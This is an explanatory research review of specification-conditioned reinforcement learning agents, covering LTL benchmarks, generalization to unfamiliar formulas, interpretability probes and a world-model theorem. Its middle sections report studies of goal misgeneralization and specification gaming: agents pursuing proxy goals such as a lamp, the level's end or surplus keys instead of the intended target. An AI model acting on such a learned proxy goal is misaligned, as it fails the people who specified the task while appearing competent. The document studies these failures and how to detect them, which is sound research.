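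The size of the drop also depends on the choice of unfamiliar formulas. In the earlier GenZ-LTL paper, Guo and colleagues compared the same five methods in ZoneEnv on four formulas from the DeepLTL paper and four more complex ones of their own. From the first set to the second, DeepLTL's average fell only from 91% to 87%, while RAD-embeddings' average fell from 94% to 70%.

### Longer chains and more alternatives

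To study length separately, Guo and colleagues tested agents on LetterWorld tasks that require reaching letters in order, with nothing to avoid. As the sequences grew from two letters to ten, the success rates of LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL fell steadily.

Guo and colleagues also added alternatives, turning a task like F(a ∧ F l) into F((a ∨ b) ∧ F(k ∨ l)). This tests unfamiliarity better than increasing length does, because extra options cannot make the task harder. Every trace that satisfies the first formula also satisfies the second, so an agent could ignore b and k and do just as well. Yet the success rates of LTL2Action and DeepLTL tended to fall as the number of alternatives rose. The most plausible cause is that the networks had trouble with the new encodings, as Guo and colleagues also suggest.

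When agents succeeded, they often needed fewer steps if there were more alternatives, as expected with more letters to choose from. But GCRL-LTL's step counts hardly changed, perhaps because its planner's learned weights do not always give the shortest path.

In tasks with letters to avoid, the alternatives have the opposite effect. Under ¬(a ∨ b) U c, the agent must avoid two letters instead of one, so a drop in success may simply mean that the task got harder. On these tasks, even GenZ-LTL's success rate fell as the chains got longer and the bans more extensive, although it had the fewest violations.

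A formula's length and shape can affect the same method differently. The GenZ-LTL paper tests methods on ZoneEnv chains of up to twelve subgoals, with twice the usual time limit. On chains with nothing to avoid, LTL2Action did better than DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL, although it had done much worse than both on the nested formulas. Guo and colleagues point out that a long chain still has a fairly simple parse tree. Unfamiliar nesting may therefore be a bigger problem for LTL2Action than extra length.

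### Endless tasks

On endless tasks, the methods differ mainly in their violation rates. Guo and colleagues tested GCRL-LTL, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL on LetterWorld tasks in which the agent must repeatedly visit five letters and never touch six others. The violation rates were 56%, 37% and 3%, respectively. On similar tasks with the robot arm, they were 25%, 6% and zero.

An endless task involves many more visits than a finite one, which may help explain why DeepLTL violated 37% of the endless LetterWorld tasks but only 3% of the finite ones. In ZoneEnv, DeepLTL violated 9% of the familiar finite tasks, or about 3.5% per subgoal. It violated 34% of the recurrence tasks, but the episodes without a violation contained about 45 rounds of two zones each, so the rate was only about 0.5% per visit.

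One likely reason each visit is safer in a longer task is that the zones don't move during an episode. Once the robot has gone from blue to green and back without touching a forbidden zone, it can follow almost the same route again. The violation rate may therefore depend mostly on how many layouts contain a dangerous route for that policy, rather than on how long the robot drives. If the zones moved, a safe first round would be weaker evidence that the next would be safe.

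### Averages that leave out the failures

SpecRLBench reports two more numbers that can make a poor agent look good. It averages the number of steps only over successful episodes and the number of accepting visits only over episodes without a violation.

On the familiar LetterWorld formulas, LTL2Action had the lowest average step count of the five methods, at 6.5, compared with 6.8 for GenZ-LTL. But these averages include only successful episodes, and LTL2Action succeeded in 59% of episodes, compared with 98% for GenZ-LTL. If an agent tends to succeed only when the letters happen to be close together, its average leaves out the episodes that would have taken longer. If every failure counted as the full 75 steps, the averages would be about 35 steps for LTL2Action and 8 for GenZ-LTL.

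The averages for accepting visits similarly leave out episodes that violate the formula. On the response tasks in ZoneEnv, DeepLTL averages 43.9 visits, 79% of GenZ-LTL's 55.8, but these averages exclude 32% of DeepLTL's episodes and only 5% of GenZ-LTL's. A violation makes the formula permanently false, so it would be reasonable to count those episodes as zero. The averages would then be 29.8 and 53.0, and DeepLTL's would be only 56% of GenZ-LTL's.

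Guo and colleagues treat both numbers as secondary measures of efficiency, which is fair if readers look at the success or violation rate first. To compare speed more cleanly, one could run two methods on the same layouts and count only the layouts where both succeed.

### More propositions

The formulas in SpecRLBench's main comparison all use the propositions from training. In *JAXOLOTL*, Jackermeier and colleagues studied the effect of increasing the number of propositions. They trained each method in FrankaZoneEnv, the robot-arm environment, with increasing numbers of colored spheres, and always tested it on the same tasks, which use only the first eight colors. Adding spheres therefore made training harder without making the test tasks longer or more complex.

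Every method except GenZ-LTL with observation reduction got worse as the number of propositions grew. StructLTL was the best of the others with up to nine propositions, but its success rate dropped sharply beyond that. GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL without the reduction had lost most of their success by eleven propositions.

Jackermeier and colleagues attribute this mainly to grounding, which here means learning which part of the observation belongs to which proposition. Each new color adds its own sensor readings, and the network has to learn from rewards which readings go with "orange" and which with "purple". Seeing one subgoal at a time does not remove this difficulty, as the results for GCRL-LTL show. Methods that receive whole sequences must also handle a number of possible sequences that grows quickly with the number of colors. Eight colors give 8⁵, or about 33,000, ways to list five targets,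 and eleven give about 161,000, even before adding anything to avoid.

Observation reduction avoids the problem because a programmer has already connected each color name to its sensor readings. The network receives only the "reach" and "avoid" signals, so a ninth or eleventh color makes no difference to its input. In principle, it could even handle a color that was absent from training, as long as the program specified which readings to use. This is useful engineering, but the perfect score doesn't show that the network learned to ground eleven propositions.

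### New values for a known kind of symbol

*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) aims to help the network apply what it learns about one proposition to similar ones. Earlier methods represent each proposition as a separate token, so what a network learns about "gripper at position 1" need not help with "gripper at position 2". PlatoLTL treats propositions as instances of a predicate, a statement with blanks to fill in. For instance, pos(x, y, z) means that the gripper is at certain coordinates, and has(c) means that it is holding cube c. A small neural network for each predicate turns the values into a vector, which replaces the token in the encoding of the formula. Nearby positions can then get similar vectors, so the policy can act sensibly on a position it never encountered in training.

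PlatoLTL aims to generalize both to new formula structures and to new parameter values. Cloete and colleagues built it on top of StructLTL and compared it with three alternatives. One divides the range of values into bins and treats each bin as a separate proposition. Another adds the values to the observation, and the third uses them to adjust the network's encoding of the observation.

In a version of ZoneEnv with a four-legged robot and zones in arbitrary colors, PlatoLTL succeeded in 95% to almost 100% of episodes, depending on the formula. In a grid world where propositions are coordinates, it succeeded in 86% to almost 100%. The alternatives generally did much worse. The bins came closest to PlatoLTL in the grid world, where each bin matches one square.

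A better encoding was not enough for the hardest environment, in which an arm must pick up cubes and place them at given positions and angles. There the success rates stayed near zero, because an untrained arm almost never completes such a subgoal by chance and so gets no reward to learn from. Cloete and colleagues therefore add a term to the reward at each step,

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s and s′ are the states before and after the action. Φ measures roughly how close the agent is to the current subgoal and how far from anything forbidden. The discounted sum of these terms over an episode depends only on the starting state, since the values in between cancel and Φ is zero at the end. The extra reward guides learning without changing which policy is best. With it, success rates rose to between 76% and 97%.

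PlatoLTL generalizes to new values of the predicates it was trained on, but a new predicate, such as "the cube is hot", would need its own network and more training. The training and test formulas use the same predicates and take their values from the same ranges, so a new value usually lies among familiar ones. The method also helps only if a proposition's meaning varies with its values in some regular way, as it does with coordinates but would not with arbitrary serial numbers.

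### Other robots and other worlds

The remaining variants of SpecRLBench change the environment. Success rates fell when Guo and colleagues replaced a simple point robot with a car and then a four-legged robot, lidar with camera images, and still zones with moving ones. They ran these tests only on familiar formulas, so they didn't test how a new formula and a new environment interact.

The comparison between robots also doesn't test transfer. Each robot needs its own policy, because a policy that outputs a speed and a turning rate cannot control the joints of a four-legged robot. The lower scores mean that the methods learn less well with a more complicated robot, not that a trained policy fails on a different robot.

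The team tasks do test transfer, because several robots each run a policy that was trained without other robots, while a central program tracks the formula and assigns subgoals. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 80% of episodes when each robot had its own task, but in 69% when robots had to be in certain zones at the same time. DeepLTL's success rates were 63% and 51%. Arriving together may require one robot to wait for another, and these policies cannot communicate.

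### Why seeing less of the formula can help

GenZ-LTL's network receives less of the formula than the networks of DeepLTL, RAD-embeddings and LTL2Action, but GenZ-LTL's success rate dropped least on the longer formulas. This seems surprising, because receiving more of the formula should help an agent plan better.

Part of the explanation is that a long formula contains hardly anything new for GenZ-LTL. With four colors that never overlap, there are 4 × 2³ = 32 subgoals with one color to reach and any selection of the other three to avoid, and training can cover all of them. But there are up to 32⁵, or about 34 million, sequences of five such subgoals, so a network that takes whole sequences as input will almost always get one that wasn't in its training. GCRL-LTL's results fit this explanation too, because it lost points in ZoneEnv mostly by being slow, and its 66% on the unfamiliar LetterWorld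 formulas is above the 59% predicted from length.

The test tasks may also give an agent little reason to look ahead. Ignoring later subgoals barely lowers the success rate when finishing the current subgoal leaves the later ones achievable, and the task lists in SpecRLBench suggest that it almost always does. The automaton already marks as forbidden any label that would make the formula permanently false, and in the standard ZoneEnv the robot can always drive back to a zone that it needs.

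Three of the ten finite ZoneEnv formulas offer a choice of first target, such as blue or magenta, but the rest of the task is the same whichever target the agent chooses. The alternatives in the LetterWorld chains work the same way.

In LetterWorld, the layout could in theory make the best copy of a letter to visit depend on what the agent must avoid next. After reaching one copy, the agent might be surrounded by letters it must now avoid, so the other copy would have been a better choice. Two forbidden letters occupy four squares, and they trap the agent only if those squares are exactly its four neighbors. In a random layout, the chance of this is about 1 in 195,000.

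Detours could still use up the time limit, but GenZ-LTL's successful episodes on the unfamiliar formulas finished well within it, taking 13 of 75 steps in LetterWorld and 499 of 1,000 in ZoneEnv. The right action regularly depends on something outside the current subgoal only in the team tasks that need good timing, where the missing information is about the other robots. GenZ-LTL did much worse on the conveyor belts and in ZoneEnv-NM, where early choices do depend on later subgoals.

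On SpecRLBench's finite tasks for a single robot, methods that read more of the formula thus risk unfamiliar inputs, and the extra reading can improve little except speed. DeepLTL did not show even that improvement, since its successful episodes on the unfamiliar formulas took more steps than GenZ-LTL's in all three environments.

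## How can one tell which goal an agent has learned?

An agent's success in training usually fits several goals, so it can't show which one the agent has learned. Suppose the parcel stood under a lamp in every training building. A robot that drives to the parcel and a robot that drives to the lamp would earn the same reward in every episode, and more such episodes would not show which goal a robot had learned. The goal it learned would depend on the inductive bias of its network and training algorithm, meaning their tendency to find some solutions more easily than others. If the lamp is easier to see than the parcel, the robot may well learn to drive to lamps.

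The two robots behave differently once someone moves the lamp. A robot that steers around the shelves and stops under the lamp, with the parcel in another aisle, still has its skills but uses them for the wrong task. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as an agent earning little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward from the one in training. A robot that drove into shelves or went around in circles would instead have lost competence. The paper's conference slides illustrate this loss with a video game in which a change of contrast corrupts what the agent sees.

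Goal misgeneralization also differs from specification gaming, where the unwanted behavior satisfies the formula and scores well. The robot under the lamp has not satisfied F parcel, even though the formula is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise notes that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the goal is perfectly specified, and adds that a faulty specification and a wrongly learned goal can occur together.

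Langosco and colleagues also turn the distinction between a wrong goal and lost competence into a calculation. For an observed trajectory τ, they compare two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = the sum over rewards R of η(R) × p(τ | R)

p_device(τ) = the sum over policies d of η(d) × p(τ | d)

One test compares two probabilities for a trajectory τ. The first, p_agent, is the probability that an agent optimizing some reward R would produce τ, averaged over the candidate rewards with prior weights η. The second, p_device, is the probability that a fixed rule without a goal would produce it. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if its test reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. In a small grid where every square was a candidate goal, a policy that kept going to the goal's old position counted as an agent with probability 0.9999, compared with 0.07 for a policy that got stuck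 when its starting position changed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and someone still has to choose the candidate goals.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs from the left end of a level, past enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall, then moved the coin to random reachable places. Across ten random seeds, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They did get the coin more often than a policy that couldn't see it would have by accident, so the coin still had some influence.

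"Run to the end of the level" could mean moving right or reaching the wall. To separate these goals, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, so its behavior was better described as moving right. But its value function gave the highest estimates to states just before the wall, and the coin did not significantly affect those estimates. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different proxies for the coin. Such a mismatch could matter for a method like DeepLTL, which uses a value function to choose the plan and a policy to carry it out.

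Agents misgeneralized far less often when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. In a similar experiment, a mouse was trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. Partial variation helped less here. When the cheese was placed randomly within a region around that corner, the agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner still brings the mouse close to the cheese, whereas running to the end of a level is clearly the wrong strategy when the coin is in the middle.

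Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so rare levels have little weight. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes instead to minimize the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the reward it could have got. A kind of level in which the agent fails completely then matters however rare it is. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary randomized training, although they did not always find the policy the theory calls for. Neither objective would help the warehouse robot if every building available for training had its parcel under a lamp.

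A third experiment is closer to tasks with subgoals. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test the ratio was reversed, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had learned to pursue the subgoal of collecting keys even when more keys didn't help with the task.

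### When the answer depends on the comparison

Even a consistent choice between two objects can be misleading. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, which suggests it had learned "find something yellow" rather than "find a line".

A LessWrong post, *Colour Versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same experiment with 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. Most preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and a few chose each about half the time. But when the red line was replaced with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line. A researcher who had tested only the red line would have concluded that these agents cared about color, and would have wrongly predicted their choices with the green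 line.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned one goal and then another. Each agent then faced all 276 pairs of 24 objects, in 100 episodes per pair. Brown and Young tried to summarize each agent's choices by giving every object a score, with

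P(A rather than B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require these agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, but they mostly did. Shape usually influenced their choices more than color did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found for the yellow line. So a rule like "agents learn colors first" may not hold from one setup to another.

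An agent trained first on one object and then on another also kept valuing features of the first, even those that the second stage never rewarded. If both goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young explain much of this with a simple model in which each feature has a weight and training raises the weights of the goal's features until their sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 10, all features are equally easy to learn and the weights start at zero. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 5 each. When the goal changes to a red ring, red already supplies 5 of the 10, so training adds only 2.5 each to red and ring. The agent would then prefer a black cross to a black ring, even though its most recent goal was a ring. The full model, which also allows some features to be easier to learn than others,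 predicted the agents' choices better than a version that ignored the first stage of training, but only slightly better than one that ignored the order of the stages.

These results come from one type of network and one seed per agent, and the 100 agents with different seeds show how much the seed can matter. Still, the results make it reasonable to ask about a robot's training history, because a robot that first learned to fetch single parcels and only later received longer formulas might keep some of its early habits.

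### What a formula settles and what it leaves open

The agents in CoinRun got no description of their task and had to infer it from rewards. A specification-conditioned agent has an advantage because its formula changes from one episode to the next. A robot that always drove to the lamp would fail whenever the formula required only a hammer at the other end of the building. In ZoneEnv, where the formulas and the positions of the zones vary, no fixed goal such as "drive to the right-hand wall" could earn much reward.

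The formula doesn't specify what its symbols refer to. If every parcel in training stood under a lamp and every hammer beside a red door, a network could treat "parcel" as lamp and "hammer" as red door and still satisfy every training formula. In a new building where the parcels weren't under lamps, the robot could wait under a lamp while the tracker correctly showed that F parcel ("eventually reach a parcel") was still unsatisfied. Hoftijzer and colleagues (2024) describe a navigation agent with a similar fault, which searched for a wall color instead of its target. Observation reduction in GenZ-LTL prevents some of these mistakes because a programmer decides which sensor readings belong to which symbol.

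A network can also connect a symbol to an action instead of an object. In ConveyorWorldSimple, a is always in room A, so a policy could follow the rule "if the formula ends in a, take the belt to room A" without representing where a is. This policy would use the last subgoal and get a perfect score, but it would fail if someone swapped the two tiles.

Finally, a formula leaves open whatever it doesn't specify. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied a simple environment in which they could specify some goals to the agent explicitly but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no apparent reason. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment determined which goal an agent pursued, acting as a second, unwritten instruction. For a warehouse robot, the formula F parcel doesn't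 specify which of several parcels to fetch, so the lighting or the position of a shelf might determine the choice. This matters only if whoever wrote the formula wanted a particular parcel.

### Four tests of behavior

An evaluator can test these possibilities by changing one thing at a time and comparing the robot's actions before and after.

| What changes | Example | Expected if the agent follows the task | Evidence against it |
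|---|---|---|---|
| Only a late subgoal | At the two belts, the task after the parcel is now the wrench, not the hammer | It takes the other belt | It takes the same belt, so the late subgoal has no effect on this choice |
| The whole formula, in the same state | Halfway to the hammer, F hammer becomes F wrench | It turns toward the wrench | It drives on to the hammer, guided by a habit or some other cue |
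| Two features that coincided in training | The lamp now hangs over an empty floor | It goes to the parcel | It goes to the lamp (a wrong goal) or wanders about (lost competence) |
| An irrelevant landmark | A key that no formula mentions lies near the route | It takes the same route as without the key | It makes a detour to the key |

For the late subgoal, action probabilities reveal more than the success rate on one task. Write p_h for the probability that the robot takes the upper belt when the task ends in "hammer", and p_w for the same probability when it ends in "wrench". With the hammer upstairs, the wrench downstairs and both tasks equally common, the success rate of an otherwise perfect robot is

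½ × p_h + ½ × (1 − p_w) = ½ + ½ × (p_h − p_w).

Any amount by which the average exceeds 50% therefore comes from the difference between the two probabilities. A robot with p_h at 0.90 and p_w at 0.85 succeeds 90% of the time on the hammer task, but its average is only 52.5%. The difference must be zero for the GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL networks because they never receive the last subgoal at the belts.

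If the robot doesn't change its action when the task changes, this counts against it only if the two tasks call for different actions, which they don't if each room contains both tools. If the robot does change its action, it might have memorized that "hammer" goes with the upper belt rather than planned. The evaluator should therefore also swap the tools between the rooms. A robot that looks for the hammer will then take the lower belt, provided it can observe where the tools are.

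The tracker stores the progress, so the experimenter can easily replace the whole remaining formula at any step. A useful control is to substitute a formula that is written differently but has the same meaning, like the two equivalent ZoneEnv formulas in SpecRLBench. If this changes the robot's behavior, the robot is reacting to how the formula is written.

The test with coinciding features needs more than one replacement, as the red and green lines show, and it also needs a check on competence. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) first estimate what an agent can do, then compare its behavior on a task with the best those abilities would allow. The same method works for the robot. If it reaches a lone parcel in 90% of episodes and a lone hammer in 90%, it should reach one after the other in about 81%, assuming the two steps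 don't interact. A rate of 50% would suggest a problem other than poor driving.

### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the test with an irrelevant landmark on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model received a small grid world as text and chose one move at a time toward a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every episode.

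The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of episodes, and 75% of its moves that were not on a shortest path went toward the key. The success rate alone would have shown almost none of this, because the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of episodes.

In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of about 100 episodes, whereas an agent indifferent to it would have done so about half the time. The model's success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without the key. This difference could be due to chance, so the evidence that the key attracted the model is stronger than the evidence that it lowered the success rate.

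The keys-and-chests agent learned from rewards that keys were worth collecting. But GPT-OSS-20B got no reward for keys in these experiments, and Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it associated keys with progress in games because of its earlier training. If so, landmark tests on agents that use pretrained networks should include objects meaningful to people, even if no training formula for the task mentions them.

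### Reading a network and changing it

Behavioral tests cover only the situations someone thought to try. Researchers can also examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes between observation and action. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from these activations, such as whether the robot will take the upper belt. A linear probe learns a vector w_k for each possible answer k and picks the answer with the highest score w_k · g, where g is the vector of activations.

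If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. The probe may even have computed the answer itself from raw facts about the scene. To check, researchers compare it with a probe that gets only the observation. To find out whether the network uses the information, they change the activations so that the probe's output changes, and see whether the agent's behavior changes to match.

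Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did both with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, so early moves can prevent later success, as they can on the conveyor belts. The agent was model-free, meaning its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a planning algorithm. Its recurrent network could store information between moves.

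For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would next step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would next push a box off it, and in which direction. Both did far better than probes given only the board. The predictions for all squares often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for a few steps before its first move, which gave the network more time to compute.

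For the intervention, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The agent then completed the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34%. When the intervention targeted a box's route instead of the agent's, it worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors. These effects are large, although the 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of 25 handmade ones, so they were less varied than 200 separately designed levels would be.

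Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, got similar results with their own version of the network. Six steps of extra thinking time let it solve an additional 4.7% of levels. When it failed these levels without the extra time, it was typically too greedy, pushing the first box onto a target about four steps earlier than in the successful solution. The myopic robot makes a similar mistake when it fetches the nearest parcel and ends up in the wrong room.

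Taufeeque and colleagues consider their interventions conclusive evidence that the network represents a plan that causes its actions, but the probes gave very little evidence that it compares several plans and picks the best. A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), describes part of the mechanism. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. At obstacles, negative values spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can emerge.

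These studies are good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a network that takes later steps into account, but weaker evidence about which goal the network has learned. A plan specifies what an agent is about to do, and a robot that has learned to go to lamps could plan its route to the lamp just as well. To learn which goal the plan serves, a researcher would still have to move the lamp and see where the network's planned route ends.

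### A map that is easier to read than to change

Arghal and colleagues also used probes to test whether GPT-OSS-20B's wrong moves came from a wrong goal or an inaccurate internal representation of the grid. A small neural network correctly identified about 70% of the grid's cells from activations recorded before the model began its written reasoning. Its predicted positions for the agent and the goal were off by less than two cells on average, even in the largest grids.

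They then computed the best moves on this decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded map. If the map reflects what the model represented, many of these errors came from misjudging where things were while still trying to reach the goal. A purely behavioral test would have counted them as failures to head for the goal.

But on average, about 83% of all moves were right on the decoded map, compared with about 87% in the real grid, so the decoded map isn't a better account of the model's behavior overall. Arghal and colleagues attribute the lower figure to their method, which reduces a blurred position to a single square. Some matches between wrong moves and the map may also be coincidences, since there are only four possible directions.

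A probe could also decode some of the model's upcoming moves. After the model's reasoning, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore had some information about later moves, but the probe could rarely recover a long plan.

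Interventions were much less successful than in Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a grid with the agent or the goal somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the description of the grid or just before the answer. The probes could therefore read the map in places where changing it made no difference, so a successful probe is not enough to explain an agent's choices.

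Neither the Sokoban agents nor GPT-OSS-20B received an LTL formula, so their results don't show what the networks of LTL2Action or DeepLTL represent. The same methods would need some adapting to study those networks. A probe that found "hammer" in DeepLTL's encoding of its subgoals would show very little, because the hammer is already in the input. Probing for something that depends on both the formula and the building would be more informative, such as which belt the robot will take, several steps before it has to choose. An experimenter could then change that part of the activations while leaving the formula and the observation alone. If the robot took the other belt, this would suggest that the network selects a route in advance. If the decoded route also changed whenever the last subgoal did, this would suggest that the network selects the route in order to reach that subgoal.

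### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measurement can reveal an agent's goal as an objective property. They criticize, among other work, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which treats a system as directed toward a goal to the extent that one can predict its actions by assuming it is optimizing for that goal.

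One objection to inferring a goal from behavior is that the same behavior fits both narrow and broad descriptions of the goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. Its behavior in one maze fits all of these, and an observer can always add another distinction. The environment can also hide the goal. If the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it turns, an observer can't tell whether it was moving randomly or pursuing the black hole. Similarly, if every route through a building leads past a parcel, a robot's passing the parcel doesn't show that it was trying to reach it.

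Rajcic and Søgaard do not think that looking inside an agent settles which goal it has learned. Different networks can implement the same goal in different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the agent, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This suggests that a method for recognizing a goal in one network may not work in another. The result has little bearing on the Sokoban probes, which use the activations of a single trained agent rather than the raw weights of many.

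The best reply is that attributing a goal can be useful without being objective in this sense. Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept this. They want researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings, but they don't consider the measures misguided. MacDermott and colleagues guard against the most trivial attributions. Any behavior is optimal for a goal that consists of behaving exactly that way, so they allow candidate goals to refer only to states of the environment, not to the agent's actions.

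The maze experiments support both sides. Many agents that seemed to care about color changed their preference when the red line became green, as one would expect if the answer depends on how the observer asks. But Brown and Young's scores predicted about nine in ten of the choices not used to fit them, which an arbitrary description of the agents would not have done.

The evaluator of a specification-conditioned agent can ask a narrower question than "what does it want?", because the formula states the intended goal and the evaluator can list the alternative goals that would matter for the job. For example, an experiment could refute the claim that a robot given F parcel drives to the parcel and not to the lamp when they are in different aisles. The same experiment would not show whether the robot would also drive to an empty box of the same size, so if the warehouse contains empty boxes,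 the evaluator needs to test that separately.

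## Does success on many goals show that the agent has a model of its environment?

Under strict conditions, success on many goals shows that an agent has a model of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent determine, up to a known error, how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Anyone who can give the agent goals and observe its choices can therefore compute a world model, which is enough information about how actions change the state to simulate the environment. The theorem uses sequential goals written in LTL, and the paper suggests applying its procedure for computing the model to agents such as LTL2Action, GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL.

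### What the theorem requires

The theorem assumes that the environment is finite, has at least two actions, and is stationary, meaning that its transition probabilities never change. The agent must observe the full state, and its policy must be deterministic. Every state must also be reachable from every other. This last condition excludes the environments that best expose a failure to plan ahead: the conveyor-belt building, where the robot can never leave the room it enters, and ZoneEnv-NM, where nothing brings back the green zones.

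A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. Each subgoal names particular states and actions, and the agent must achieve it now, at the next step or eventually. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy, where δ is the failure rate. If the best policy succeeds at a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

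Write p for the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and p̂ for the estimate computed from the agent's choices. For n above 1, the theorem guarantees that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p, so the bound is widest at p = 0.5 and zero if the outcome is certain or impossible. These are its values for p = 0.3:

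| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

For any δ below 1, the bound approaches zero as the depth grows. So even an agent that usually fails must contain accurate information about the environment, provided that its failure rate does not rise on very deep goals.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. For an event with probability 0.001, the error bound at depth 201 and δ = 0.1 is 0.0033, more than three times the event's probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions at that depth without having learned that the event can happen. This is a serious gap if the event is dangerous, such as a fall down a lift shaft.

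### How paired goals reveal a probability

Suppose a robot at a shelf tries to grab a parcel, and the grab succeeds with probability 0.3. An evaluator who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal with two options:

- Press the green button, then attempt the grab ten times, with at most k successes.
- Press the red button, then attempt the grab ten times, with more than k successes.

The buttons stand for any two different actions and serve only to commit the robot to an option. After that, the robot has to keep returning to the shelf and grabbing, but it can't influence how many attempts succeed, so the best it can do is pick the more likely option at the start.

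| k | At most k successes (green) | More than k successes (red) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

An optimal robot presses red for k up to 2 and green from 3 on. The evaluator tries every k from 0 to 10, finds the smallest k at which the robot presses green, and divides it by the number of attempts, which gives 3/10. The estimate depends only on the robot's first action, so the robot never has to carry out the attempts. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model. Unlike a probe, the procedure needs no access to the network's activations.

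A less capable robot makes the estimate less precise. With δ = 0.5, either button is acceptable at k = 2 and k = 3, because the less likely option is still more than half as likely as the other. The first green press can then come at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4. This is within the theorem's bound, which is just over 0.20 here. (Each attempt takes two subgoals, one for the grab and one for its result, and the button adds another, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21.)

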